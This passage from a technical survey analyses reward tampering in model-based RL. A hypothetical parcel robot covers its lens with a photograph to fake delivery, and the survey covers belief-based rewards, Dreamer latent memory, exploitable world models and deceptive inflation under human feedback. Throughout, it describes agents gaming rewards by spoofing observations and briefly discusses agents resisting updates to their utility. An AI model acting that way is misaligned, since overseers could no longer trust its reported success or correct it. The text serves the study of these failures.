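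For the parcel robot, let the utility be 1 if the parcel is on the shelf and 0 if it is on the floor. Then u(h) is simply the probability, given the history, that the parcel is on the shelf. Suppose the robot has covered the lens with a perfect photograph. The camera would deliver the same image whether the parcel was on the shelf or on the floor, so Bayes' rule gives

P(shelf | image, covered) = P(shelf) × P(image | shelf, covered) / P(image | covered) = P(shelf) × 1/1 = P(shelf).

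If the robot knows that it hasn't moved the parcel, the image from the covered lens doesn't change the probability, which stays at 0. A planner that uses this utility therefore scores covering the lens at 0. With the success rates from the earlier table, it scores carrying the parcel at 0.80. The head that scored only the final image gave covering the lens 0.941 and carrying the parcel 0.792.

This calculation works because the history includes the robot's own actions. The same final image is good evidence of success after the robot has lifted and carried, but no evidence after the command that put the print over the lens. Hibbard says his result therefore doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau's, because their agents' utilities depend only on observations.

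Hibbard worked out two small examples in full. In one, the environment has three hidden true-or-false variables. The agent normally sees two of them, but it can use a simple delusion box to replace both readings with values it chooses. It earns 1 whenever a separate part of its action matches the third variable. The variables repeat a cycle of seven combinations, with a 1% chance of a random disturbance at each step. An agent that watches the readings can infer the third variable about 99% of the time, while one that keeps overwriting them loses track of the cycle and is right only half the time, so the agent does not use the delusion box.

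In the other example, the agent has to predict a variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. An observant agent is right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the remaining step, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. An agent that leaves the box on permanently averages 0.5.

Hibbard concludes from this that such agents generally won't deceive themselves, because getting more reward requires more accurate estimates of the hidden state, so they have to keep observing. But both examples reward the agent for guessing correctly, which makes observation directly valuable. The parcel robot, by contrast, is rewarded for where the parcel is. Once it is certain that the parcel is on the shelf and will stay there, covering the lens doesn't change its score. Hibbard acknowledges a version of this, noting that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic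 world no longer needs to observe it. Scoring beliefs removes the gain from faking an observation, but the agent has a reason to keep its sensors clear only if it could use the information later, for instance to notice that a parcel has fallen.

### Rewards based on histories and on beliefs

Hibbard showed that his proposal worked in these examples but did not prove that it works for a broad class of agents. Everitt and colleagues later analyzed it more generally. They model the problem as a partially observed Markov decision process, a standard description of an agent that acts in a world whose full state it can't see. They add a variable Θ that describes how task-relevant features, such as the parcel's position, appear in the observation. The observation o then depends on both the state s and Θ, written o = O(s; Θ). Some changes in Θ are harmless, such as those that occur when the robot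 turns its head. The agent tampers with the reward function's input if it pushes Θ beyond the range that the designers intended.

The analysis uses causal influence diagrams, which have arrows from each variable to the variables it affects. If a chain of arrows runs from an action through Θ and the observation to a reward, tampering may be what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental goal, a means to a higher reward. If no such chain exists, the diagram rules this out. The diagram for a standard reinforcement-learning agent has such a chain, but this does not show that the agent will tamper, because an arrow indicates only a possible influence.

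In the small grid with the fake diamonds, the agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and each visit to the special tile adds a fake to one of them. The agent earns the most by filling all four with fakes and then going to the goal area, although the grid contains only one real diamond. If it tries to add a fifth fake, all the fakes disappear.

One solution is to let the reward depend on the whole history of observations and actions. Everitt and colleagues show that a history-based reward function without the tampering problem exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. Their proof uses the fact that the history records every action, so the reward function can check whether the agent has followed that policy so far and give reward only if it has. In the grid, it would reward an agent that takes one step up and one step to the right, then stops.

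This proves very little about what a designer can build, because anyone who could write down the right policy could install it directly and would not need a planner. A useful reward function has to recognize success however the agent achieves it, including by routes the designers never thought of. The result does establish that the information in the history is sufficient for any task that a fixed policy can reliably do. It does not show whether a head could learn to use that information from a realistic set of examples.

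The other solution is a version of Hibbard's that is closer to current agents. The reward function takes in a belief state instead of the whole history. A belief state is the summary of the history that the agent uses to predict what comes next, such as a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. Observations then affect the reward only by changing what the agent believes. A belief state can't contain more information than the history, but it is much shorter and contains everything the agent uses to plan.

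In Everitt and colleagues' pseudocode for such an agent, the agent predicts future belief states, scores each with the current reward function, and chooses the policy with the highest expected total. A planner that scores imagined rollouts with a learned head has the same structure. However, "belief state" describes DreamerV3's latent state better than TD-MPC's, because TD-MPC's reflects only the current observation.

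A belief-based agent could have a new reason to interfere with itself, because its reward now depends on the predictive model that produces its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways of planning when that model may change. An agent that takes into account that its later actions will follow from a different model may have an instrumental goal to preserve the present one. If it instead plans as if the present model will stay in use, it has no instrumental goal to influence the model. Both results assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The planner in the pseudocode uses the second method.

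These results describe the best plan under a given objective, which a learning agent may not find. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents in a grid where they had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also earned reward for relieving three artificial needs, and some had an extra action that reset the needs to zero, which tampered with the reward function's input. The total reward from relief could not exceed the level of need at the start, so it was at most 0.75 per episode. Metoyer calculated the best plan for each of 200 sampled layouts, and it always solved the task, used the reset once or twice, and earned at least 1.46.

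The agents did far worse than that. With the reset action, they learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, against 71 of 80 without it. They were trained with PPO, a common algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error and doesn't plan ahead, and the behaviour of those with the reset action stayed close to random. In a further experiment, agents learned the task in every run when each reset carried a penalty of 0.1. A planner with an accurate model might have found the better plan. An agent such as DreamerV3, which also learns its behaviour by practice, could be more prone to this failure than such a planner, though Metoyer's experiments didn't include one. Removing the incentive to tamper is therefore not always enough if the action carries little or no penalty and the learner finds it early.

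### When the belief state lacks the outcome

Everitt and colleagues conclude that belief-based rewards solve the tampering problem as long as the belief state represents progress on the task and the reward function interprets that state accurately.

The first condition fails when the history doesn't show which outcome occurred. Suppose the robot chooses at random between the parcel and an identical dummy box. Its belief that the parcel is on the shelf should be 0.5, and no later image of the shelf will change that. The belief-based reward is therefore 0.5 whichever box the robot chose, which is too high if it chose the dummy and too low if it chose the parcel. But this reward avoids the false certainty of a head that scores the image as a full success.

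It can also lead the robot to look for evidence. If the gripper contains a scale, weighing the boxes before choosing one raises the expected score from 0.5 to nearly 1, so the planner will include weighing. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a reward function could go further and reward the agent only when it is clear that the task is complete. The agent would then have to produce a history that reveals the outcome, if such a history is possible.

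Even when the history is enough to establish the outcome, the belief state may omit it. World models usually learn by predicting future observations, so training encourages them to represent the parcel's position only if it affects what the camera might later show. In the diamond grid, the agent can clear its view with a fifth fake, so a model that retains the real diamond's location will make better predictions. If someone glued the photograph permanently over the parcel robot's lens, every future image would be the same wherever the parcel was, and a model could drop the parcel from its latent state without making worse predictions. Between these extremes, whether a latent state retains the parcel's position depends on how the model was trained and has to be tested.

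The model's belief may also be false. The calculation with Bayes' rule assumed that the robot's model included the effect of a print over the lens on the image. A model that had learned only that such images go with parcels on shelves could infer, after the lens was covered, that the parcel had arrived. The robot would then score the photograph as a success because of this false belief.

Hibbard replies to this kind of objection that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is true of errors that affect everyday behaviour, which designers will probably notice and correct. But a model can be accurate about almost everything and still be wrong about what a covered lens implies. Such an error can leave every image prediction accurate, in which case ordinary training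 provides no signal to correct it.

### When the reward function misinterprets the belief

The second condition is difficult because the designer has to specify the reward before anyone knows what the learned model will look like. Hibbard proposes that the designer write a description, which the agent then matches to a structure in its model. His example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy, which requires the agent to recognize both John Smith and his health. He admits that a description may match nothing in the learned model, or several things. If it matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps learning in case a match appears.

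A description that fits several things is more dangerous for a reward head, and this ambiguity is the central difficulty in eliciting latent knowledge. The robot's model might contain one variable for whether the parcel is on the shelf and another for whether the camera shows it there. The two match as long as nobody tampers with the camera and the view is good, so a head trained on such examples could rely on either. If it relies on the second, it scores the photograph as a success even though the belief state correctly records that the parcel is on the floor.

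A head that interprets the belief state correctly can also stop doing so when the predictive model changes. Everitt and colleagues give an example with two possible states of the world. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first state as (0.9, 0.1), while another might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). Both could predict observations equally well, because prediction doesn't depend on the order in which a model stores its numbers.

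Suppose the first state is "parcel on the shelf" and the head outputs the first number. With the original model, the head gives 0.9 when the robot is almost sure of success. If the designers retrain the model and the order of the states reverses, the unchanged head gives 0.1 to an almost certain success and 0.9 to an almost certain failure. The planner would then choose plans that keep the parcel on the floor, although neither the stockroom nor the camera had changed.

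A neural network's latent state contains far more numbers, and retraining would rarely reverse them so neatly. An agent that keeps training its head along with its world model can correct for a gradual shift, but only for the kinds of state in the training data. If the data includes thousands of ordinary deliveries and no covered lenses, the head could stay accurate on deliveries while its score for a covered lens drifts, and tests on ordinary deliveries would not reveal the drift.

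An agent that anticipates such changes may resist them. Hibbard proved, under certain assumptions, that an agent able to rewrite itself would not choose to change its utility function, because it would judge the change by the function it already has. He presented this as reassuring, since the agent wouldn't rewrite itself to welcome delusion. In his later book he describes a drawback. The agent's model and the utility computed from it are approximations that the agent should improve with experience, but an agent that maximizes its current utility might calculate that it would do better by removing the updates. An agent that plans as if its present model would last has no motive to remove them, but it also has no motive to make sure that the head is adjusted when the model changes, so the designers have to do that.

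One way to do it is to translate the old reward function into the terms of the new model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) studied this problem with an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, then learns there are five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its utility function assigns values to four states, none of which exists in the new model.

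de Blanc's method looks for a map that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over the old ones. It also looks for a map in the opposite direction, and adjusts both until each model, with the help of the maps, predicts the other's movements and observations as closely as possible. In the best of ten runs, the two ends of the new corridor corresponded to the two ends of the old one, and the new middle cell was split about equally between the two old middle cells. The translated utility was 1 at the right-hand end and 0 elsewhere, as one would hope. de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it is too slow for large models.

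The corridor is also an easy case because its goal state looks different from every other state. In the stockroom, a parcel on the shelf and a perfect photograph over the lens produce the same image, so a map that matched only observations could swap the two states. To distinguish them, the map would have to use what each state leads to, such as what the camera shows after someone removes the photograph.

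## Heads that read a latent state trained to reconstruct observations

DreamerV3's reward head reads a latent state that carries memory of earlier observations, so it need not give identical images the same score. But the model learns what to keep in memory by predicting images, rewards and the ends of episodes. Those predictions don't always depend on how an image came about, so the latent state may not record whether it was spoofed.

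### The parts of a Dreamer model

In the latent state that Hafner and colleagues use, the recurrent state h is a list of numbers that changes at every step and holds what the model keeps of the history, not the full history. The stochastic state z describes the current image with a set of discrete values, which the model samples from probabilities that one of its networks outputs.

| Part | Input | Output |
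|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁ and the action aₜ₋₁ | The recurrent state hₜ |
| Encoder | hₜ and the image oₜ | The stochastic state zₜ |
| Dynamics predictor | hₜ alone | A prediction ẑₜ of the stochastic state |
| Decoder | hₜ and zₜ | A reconstruction of the image |
| Reward head | hₜ and zₜ | A predicted reward |
| Continue predictor | hₜ and zₜ | The probability that the episode goes on |

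The robot's command to cover its lens can enter h at the next step, because the sequence model takes the previous action as input. The image of the parcel on the shelf enters z through the encoder. The reward head can still read the command from h twenty steps later only if the sequence model has copied that information from each h to the next.

Training adds up five terms at every step:

L = L(reconstruction) + L(reward) + L(continue) + L(dynamics) + 0.1 × L(representation).

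The first three measure how surprising the actual image, reward and continuation were. Surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, measured in nats. It is 0 if the model was certain and right, and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it gave the event a probability of one half.

The dynamics and representation terms both use the KL divergence between the distribution for zₜ that the encoder produces with the image and the one that the dynamics predictor produces without it. The dynamics term moves the prediction towards the encoder's distribution. The representation term, at a tenth of the weight, moves the encoder towards values that are easier to predict. DreamerV3 disables both terms while the divergence is below 1 nat. Without this threshold, the model could make its states easy to predict by leaving out most of the image.

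Reconstruction shapes this latent state more than reward does. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reconstruction loss or the reward and value losses from adjusting the latent state. They found that the agent's performance depended mainly on the reconstruction loss.

### Imagined rollouts

An imagined rollout starts from a latent state that the model computed from a real recording. After that there are no images, so the encoder isn't used. At each step, the actor chooses an action, the sequence model computes the next h, the dynamics predictor supplies ẑ, and the reward head scores h and ẑ together. The next step builds on the same ẑ, whether or not it matches what a camera would have recorded. In one demonstration, Hafner and colleagues gave the model five images and had it predict the next 45 from the actions alone.

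The head therefore learns from states that contain the encoder's z, but the actor learns from the head's scores for states that contain the predicted ẑ. A spoof can look cleaner in imagination than in reality. If a print lands at a slightly different angle each time, the exact position of its edge can't be predicted from h, and the representation term pushes the encoder to leave such details out. The imagined image may then lack an edge that the real image would have.

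The command to cover the lens doesn't have this problem. The sequence model processes imagined and real commands in the same way, so the evidence is available before the robot acts, when a low score can still change the plan.

### Three conditions for a lower score

Let H₁ be the history of a real delivery and H₂ the history of a spoof that ends in the same image. Let φ be the function that turns a history into the latent state (h, z), so that the head's score is R(φ(H)). The spoof scores lower than the delivery only if

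1. the histories differ: H₁ ≠ H₂;
2. the latent state keeps the difference: φ(H₁) ≠ φ(H₂);
3. the head uses it: R(φ(H₂)) < R(φ(H₁)).

Equal histories give equal latent states, and equal latent states give equal scores, so the spoof and the delivery score the same if either of the first two conditions fails. The random draw of z can make individual scores vary, but when the histories are equal, it does so in the same way for both. If only the third condition fails, the spoof scores at least as high as the delivery.

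A reward head cannot distinguish an identical dummy box from a real parcel, because both produce the same history. Covering the lens does produce a different history, since the robot sends different commands, but the latent state may not keep that difference. In TD-MPC, the latent state reflects only the current image, so an exact photographic spoof produces the same state as a real delivery. For a Dreamer agent, whether h keeps the difference still has to be tested, and the same condition applies to a belief-based reward. Even if the latent state keeps the difference, a head that gives the maximum reward to every image of a parcel on the shelf ignores it.

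### What training gains from a memory

The reconstruction loss alone does not require the model to remember anything. The encoder computes z from the current image and the decoder receives z, so the decoder could in principle reproduce every image without information from earlier ones. The dynamics term makes memory useful. If h contains too little information to predict the next image, the encoder's z will often be far from the dynamics predictor's output, and the KL divergence will be large.

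A standard inequality describes the combined effect. Averaged over the encoder's draws of z,

−ln p(oₜ | hₜ) ≤ reconstruction loss + KL divergence.

The left side is the negative log-probability of the image under a model given only h. Ignoring the 1-nat allowance and the weights, the sum of the two losses can't fall below it. A fact stored in h can lower that minimum only if it makes some later image easier to predict.

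The reward term works differently, and its effect depends on the labels. An appearance label depends on the current image, which z already describes, so the head can predict it without any memory. An outcome label is 1 after the delivery and 0 after the spoof, even though the images match. To predict it, the head needs information in h that distinguishes the two events, and if the reward loss can adjust the sequence model, training will favour keeping that information. The designers can assign outcome labels only if they know about the photograph.

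The continue predictor can have a similar effect by accident. If an episode ends soon after a real delivery but continues after a spoof, a model that retains information about the covered lens will better predict when the episode ends. The latent state would then contain evidence of the spoof even though the training data had no label for it.

### A photograph that falls off and one that stays

Suppose that half the recordings that show a parcel on the shelf come from real deliveries, and the other half come from a lens that the robot has covered with a photograph of a parcel on the shelf. In every recording, the robot then stands still. In one version of the stockroom, the robot attaches the photograph with weak tape, which gives way after ten steps and reveals the parcel on the floor. In the other version, it uses glue and the photograph never comes off.

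A model without information about how the image was produced assigns each possibility a probability of one half, while a model with that information assigns the correct one a probability of one. The table shows how much the information reduces surprise for a spoofed recording.

| What the model predicts | Weak tape | Glue |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.69 nats, once, when the photograph falls | 0 |
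| Appearance labels | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome labels | 0.69 nats at each of the ten steps | 0.69 nats at every step |

If the robot covers the lens using weak tape, remembering that it did so helps it predict a later image, so training on reconstruction and dynamics together favours remembering. If it uses glue instead, every later image is the same as after a real delivery, so the robot could forget that it had covered the lens and predict each image just as well.

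Even the weak tape may not be enough in DreamerV3, because 0.69 nats is below the allowance of 1 nat. If everything else in the image is predictable, the dynamics and representation terms are already at their minimum, and the memory can't reduce them further. Making the photograph rarer doesn't help. If only one such recording in ten contained it, a model without the memory could still predict a fall with a probability of 40%. The surprise would then be 0.92 nats for a fall and 0.51 for no fall, both within the allowance. But if other details of the image already contribute more than 1 nat, the extra surprise counts in full, and the reward loss has no such allowance.

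The memory can change the robot's plan even if the head has learned only from appearance labels and gives the photograph a full score of 1. With the figures used earlier for the covered lens, carrying the parcel is worth 266 and covering the lens permanently is worth 328. Weak tape gives the robot ten rewarded steps, after which it needs five steps to put the photograph back. Repeated for ever, this is worth

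γ⁵ × (1 − γ¹⁰) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ¹⁵)), or about 221, with γ = 0.997.

A planner whose model predicts that the photograph will fall would therefore carry the parcel, even though its reward head scores the photograph and the delivery alike. If the tape held for 21 steps or more, covering the lens would again be the better plan.

The result for glue depends on the robot standing still. If the robot later moves its arm in front of the shelf, the arm appears in the images only if the lens is clear, so storing whether the lens is covered makes those images easier to predict. The parcel's position still has no effect on any image, so training favors storing that the lens is covered but not where the parcel is. Suppose that in one covered recording out of five, the robot delivers the parcel before covering the lens. A head trained on outcome labels that finds only the cover in h will score every covered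 state at 0.2, which is too low for the deliveries and too high for the spoofs.

The length of the training sequences matters too, because if the photograph falls off after a sequence ends, the surprise can't teach the model to preserve the command that covered the lens. Gluing the photograph in place doesn't guarantee that the model will forget, either. The KL terms apply to z, and no term directly penalizes h for storing useless information. Since keeping a record of the covered lens in h doesn't itself change the losses, the record might stay there by chance, or the sequence model might overwrite it with something that improves a prediction.

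### How well trained models remember

Some evidence on forgetting comes from tasks without spoofs. Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, trained agents on four navigation tasks in DeepMind Lab, a 3D environment where an agent has to remember things it can no longer see. After training, they froze each model and fitted a separate decoder to its latent states to find out what they contained. In their examples from Dreamer, task-relevant objects appeared in the reconstruction and then faded.

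The objects stayed in the latent states of NE-Dreamer, Bredis and colleagues' own agent. Instead of using a reconstruction loss, NE-Dreamer has a transformer that reads past latent states and actions and predicts an embedding of the next image, a list of numbers that an encoder computes from that image. NE-Dreamer also earned much more reward than DreamerV3 on all four tasks with the same model size and amount of training. Nearly all of the improvement disappeared when the researchers had it match the current image's embedding instead of the next one's.

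The decoded images are only examples and don't measure how often the model forgets, but they show that a reconstruction loss doesn't guarantee a lasting record of even useful objects. There would be even less training pressure to keep a record of a covered lens if it had no effect on later images.

The design of the memory also matters. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three Dreamer-type agents, one with a recurrent network, one with a transformer and one with a structured state-space model. A recurrent network has to copy a fact forward at every step, while a transformer can look up an earlier command directly if it is still in context. But the transformer still has to learn from the same prediction losses that the command is worth looking up.

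Designers can also prevent the reward loss from affecting the latent state. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) first let agents explore without a task, driven by curiosity or similar motives. They fitted a reward head to the latent states during this phase, but its errors did not adjust the world model. With such a head, outcome labels can't train the model to retain information about the glued photograph. If h no longer records the difference between the photograph and the delivery, the head will give both the same average score, here 0.5. In a later phase, the reward head's errors did adjust the world model, which would allow outcome labels to restore the missing information.

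### Latent states without reconstruction

A reconstruction loss trains a model to encode the whole image, including parts irrelevant to the task. In *MuDreamer*, Burchi and Timofte (2024) replaced the backgrounds of simulated control tasks with unrelated videos and found that DreamerV3 focused on background details and sometimes missed information it needed for the task. Their own agent, MuDreamer, performed better. Its latent state is trained by predicting the reward, whether the episode continues, the value (the expected sum of future rewards) and the action that led to the current image. A decoder can still show what the latent state contains, but its errors aren't used to train the rest of the model.

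MuDreamer can discard anything that doesn't help with those four predictions. Action prediction favours registering the sudden change when the photograph goes up, but not remembering it afterwards. Value prediction favours remembering the weak tape, even with appearance labels, because the rewards will stop when the photograph falls. With glue and appearance labels, future rewards are the same as after a delivery, so training doesn't favour remembering the photograph.

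Dropping reconstruction could also remove visible clues to a spoof. The edge of a badly placed print is small and doesn't affect a label based on appearance, so a model that learns mainly from rewards and values may treat it like irrelevant background. A reconstruction loss trains the model to keep the edge, but only weakly, because a thin strip of pixels contributes little to the total loss.

Dreamer-CDP, Hauri and Zenke's variant, predicts features of the next image from h. It computes those features from the image alone, so an exact spoof has the same features as the success it copies. As with reconstruction, remembering that the lens was covered helps prediction only if later images differ. On Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft, Dreamer-CDP scored 16.2% and DreamerV3 14.5%, a difference that could be chance. Removing feature prediction lowered Dreamer-CDP's score to 3.2%, while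 stopping the reward head's errors from adjusting the latent state lowered it only to 12.7%. In this agent too, most of the useful content of the latent state came from predicting observations.

Keller and colleagues compared three ways to train the latent state within one Dreamer framework: reconstruction, NE-Dreamer's prediction of the next embedding, and R2-Dreamer's method, which matches the latent state to the embedding of the current image. They combined these with 24 ways to motivate exploration. DreamerV3 with reconstruction generally did best on tasks the agents hadn't practised, but the best combination varied with the task and the sensors. The three methods also differed in their additional networks and loss weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reconstruction.

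None of these studies tested spoofs. Burchi and Timofte used control tasks and Atari games, Hauri and Zenke used Crafter, Bredis and colleagues used navigation and control tasks, and Keller and colleagues used control tasks, a simulated kitchen and a version of Crafter. None of these benchmarks is built around an action that makes the images show a success that hasn't happened, so higher scores on them do not establish which latent state would retain information about a covered lens. A researcher could find out by adding such an action and then fitting a small classifier to the frozen latent states, much as Bredis and colleagues fitted their decoder.

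### Successes that exist only in the model

A head that scores imagined states can also reward a success that the camera would never record. The model might predict that a careless throw lands the parcel on the shelf when it would fall to the floor. The head scores the imagined state correctly, so the error comes from the model's prediction.

| Plan | Predicted image | Image after the robot acts | Where the parcel is |
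|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the parcel, successfully | Shelf | Shelf | Shelf |
| Throw the parcel, with a faulty model | Shelf | Floor | Floor |
| Cover the lens | Shelf | Shelf | Floor |

Carrying out the throw produces an image the model did not predict, so training on the new recording can correct the model's dynamics. But covering the lens produces exactly the image the model predicted, and a label based on appearance would also confirm the predicted reward. The extra practice therefore provides no evidence against the spoof unless another sensor or label reveals the outcome.

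Robotics researchers have mostly studied the faulty predictions. In several recent systems, a world model generates video of what a robot would see, and a separate classifier predicts whether the task succeeded. The policy being trained is a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns images and an instruction into robot movements. In *WMPO*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained their classifier on real recordings. They labeled the last eight frames of a successful attempt as a success, and earlier clips and clips from failed attempts as failures. The classifier then scored every eight-frame clip of a generated video, and the attempt counted as a success if any clip scored above a threshold.

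Its F1 score, which combines the share of reported successes that are real with the share of real successes it finds, was above 0.95 on every task. With 128 real recordings to fit the world model, the average success rate on four simulated tasks rose from 33.6% to 47.1%, and with 1,280 recordings it reached 57.6%. On a real robot that had to fit a square block over a peg with 5 mm of clearance, the success rate rose from 53% to 70%.

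The high F1 score measures how well the classifier judges videos, not whether an imagined video matches what the robot would do. Because a single clip is enough to count an attempt as a success, one false positive can also turn a failure into a success. If each of 300 clips had an independent 0.1% chance of a false positive, about 26% of failed attempts would count as successes. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring clips overlap. Zhu and colleagues also used validation experiments to choose the threshold.

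WMPO's world model would also quickly lose the evidence that a photograph was covering the lens, because it predicts each new stretch of video from only the last four frames and the next set of actions. Once the lens has been covered for more than four frames, neither input shows how the image arose. The classifier takes only eight frames at a time, so it loses the evidence soon afterwards. In terms of the three conditions, the spoof and a delivery still have different histories, but neither network retains the difference.

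### Catching the model's errors

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, observed policies learning to exploit a world model's errors. During training, the success rate in imagined videos kept rising while the success rate in the test environment lagged behind. The two rates came closer together after they updated the world model with recordings collected using the improved policy. With the full method, average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, rose from 40.5% to 69.5%.

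The source of the new recordings mattered more than their number. On two groups of tasks, a world model trained on 1,500 recordings of the original policy led to 75.8% success. Adding 1,000 more recordings of that policy raised success to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 of the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5%. The improved policy reached situations that the original rarely did, and the world model needed data from them.

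The same update could make a spoof more attractive. Suppose the parcel robot's model has little data on covered lenses and predicts that covering the lens will produce the shelf image 60% of the time. If the head gives that image a score of 1, the plan to cover the lens scores 0.60. Carrying the parcel scores 0.80, so the robot does that. After a few trials, the model learns that covering the lens produces the image 95% of the time. Its prediction is now more accurate, but the plan's score rises to 0.95 and the robot covers the lens.

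Another approach reduces the reward when an imagined video looks unreliable. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate how far an eight-frame prediction would depart from reality. They derived its training targets by comparing generated videos with real recordings of the same actions and by measuring image quality. The reward is multiplied by 1 − αH, where H is the estimated error, from 0 to 1. Their main ablation used an α of 0.3, so even a prediction with the maximum estimated error keeps 70% of its reward.

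The network reached an AUROC of 0.94 (95% interval 0.86 to 0.99) on 50 human-labelled clips, 18 of them labelled faulty. Image quality alone reached 0.31, which is worse than chance, so a sharp picture did not indicate an accurate prediction. Average success on three groups of LIBERO tasks rose from 48.7% to 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for a version of WoVR without the update from new recordings. The correction helped on two groups but reduced success on the third from 64.0% to 61.6%. A stronger correction (α = 1) gave 66.2% on the third group.

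This method should apply almost no correction to an accurately predicted spoof. The generated video of the covered lens closely matches the real video, so a network trained on such comparisons should give it a low error score.

In *Dream to Remember*, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) used a success classifier that reads latent states, which makes it more like Dreamer's reward head. Training in imagination raised a robot policy's average success on eight simulated tasks from 63.7% to 74.8%. To keep the policy from exploiting prediction errors, they penalized departures from its original actions. For a different set of tasks, they first checked whether the available world model was good enough by training one policy to imitate real demonstrations and another to imitate the model's version of them. The second did far worse, so they had the robot learn new tasks in the environment itself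 and used the model only to rehearse old ones. This check finds models that predict badly, but a model that correctly predicts the effect of a covered lens would pass it.

### Exploitable models and hackable rewards

Better data can reduce a world model's errors, but a planner may still find the ones that remain. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if some policy is better than another in reality but worse according to the model. Suppose carrying the parcel works 80% of the time both in reality and in the model, while throwing it works 10% of the time in reality and 90% in the model. The model is exploitable because it ranks throwing above carrying.

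The paper proves that this is nearly impossible to avoid when the agent can choose from a large enough set of policies. If the set includes every policy, even those whose behaviour changes over time, a model avoids it only if it ranks all policies exactly as they rank in reality, or if all policies are equally good in the model or in reality. The theorems assume a finite number of states and actions. They prove that a wrongly ranked pair of policies exists, but not that a learning algorithm will find it or that the loss will be large.

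Restricting the agent to a short list of policies doesn't guarantee safety either, so the paper also defines a weaker form of exploitation that tolerates small losses, and derives a planning horizon within which an agent can avoid it. A short horizon helps because the model's prediction has fewer steps in which to depart from reality. As a rough calculation, if the chance of a departure is at most 1% at each step, the cumulative chance is at most 15% after 16 steps but could be as high as 95% after 300.

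A spoof does not require any such departure. The paper contrasts exploitable models with hackable rewards, where the world stays the same and two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. The parcel example fits this definition because carrying the parcel earns 0.80 under either reward, while covering the lens earns 0.95 if reward depends on the final image and 0 if it depends on the parcel's position. The paper proves that every exploitable model has a counterpart with hackable rewards, but some hackable rewards have no counterpart among faulty models. A perfect world model would remove the incentive to throw the parcel, but the robot would still cover its lens if its reward head gave the photograph the same score as a delivery.

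## Where the training labels come from

The parcel robot would cover its lens if its reward head had learned from the wrong labels, even with a perfect world model and a latent state that keeps everything. If the rewards in its training data reflect what the camera showed, the correct prediction for a covered lens is a reward of 1.

### Appearance labels and outcome labels

Even if the head receives the complete state s, including the parcel's position and whatever covers the lens, an appearance label still depends only on the observation and can be written f(O(s)). With enough data, the head's score converges on that label, so the photograph and the delivery get the same score. Outcome labels would teach the same head to score them differently.

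Labels based on appearance and labels based on outcome differ only in episodes where the appearance doesn't match the outcome. If the robot makes 10,000 deliveries in plain view and never covers its lens, the two sets of labels are identical, and training produces the same head with either. Outcome labels therefore help only if the training data includes some spoofs.

The table shows the labels that three sources would give the parcel robot for a final image of a parcel on the shelf.

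| Source of the label | Real delivery | Photograph over the lens | Dummy box on the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that reads the robot's camera | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Person who sees the same final image | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clerk who goes to the shelf and scans the parcel | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The program takes little effort to run and can label every step. A person may notice a wrong shadow that the program does not detect, or ask to see an earlier part of the video. But if the photograph is perfect and the clip starts after the robot has put the photograph up, the person has no more information than the program.

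The clerk's check is slower and more expensive, and it gives an outcome label only if the robot's tricks can't affect it. If the clerk reads the stock list instead of visiting the shelf, and the robot updates that list, the result is another appearance label. For AI assistants, a later check could examine what happens to the user. *RLHS* (2025) considers the decisions people make after using an AI system and how well those decisions serve them, which a rating given during the conversation can't reflect.

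Because checking takes effort, designers might check some episodes and label the rest from the camera. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for the best mix of full observations, which are harder to get, and partial ones, which are easier. Pooling the two kinds of labels can work badly. If the clerk checks a random fraction q of the episodes, a head that reads the full state will score a delivery at 1 and a covered lens at 1 − q. With the earlier success rates, carrying the parcel has an expected score of 0.80 and covering the lens 0.95 × (1 − q), so the robot carries the parcel only if the clerk checks more than about 16% of episodes. If the designers trained only on checked episodes, the head would score a covered lens at 0 for any q, as long as those episodes included enough covered lenses to learn from.

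### A person who judges from a log

Lang and colleagues study reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method OpenAI used for the robot hand, in a setting where the agent sees the full state but the person sees only observations. The learned reward therefore takes the full state as input, but its training labels are based on how things looked to the person.

Let τ be a sequence of states, and let its return G(τ) be the discounted sum of its rewards. The person sees the observations O(τ) and forms a belief B, which assigns a probability to each sequence that might have produced them. The person values what they see at the average return under that belief. Given two sets of observations, they choose the first with probability

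σ(β × (value of the first − value of the second)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

A larger β means that the person chooses the more valuable option more consistently. The standard method assumes that the person saw everything. If each state always produces the same observation and the supply of comparisons is unlimited, the method infers the following return, up to a constant:

G_obs(τ) = Σ B(τ′ | O(τ)) × G(τ′), with the sum taken over all sequences τ′.

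G_obs(τ) measures how good a sequence τ looks to the person, and G(τ) measures how good it actually is. The overestimation error, E⁺(τ) = max(0, G_obs(τ) − G(τ)), is how much better the sequence looks than it is. The underestimation error, E⁻(τ), is how much worse it looks. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if it has a higher average overestimation error and looks better on average. This definition doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive.

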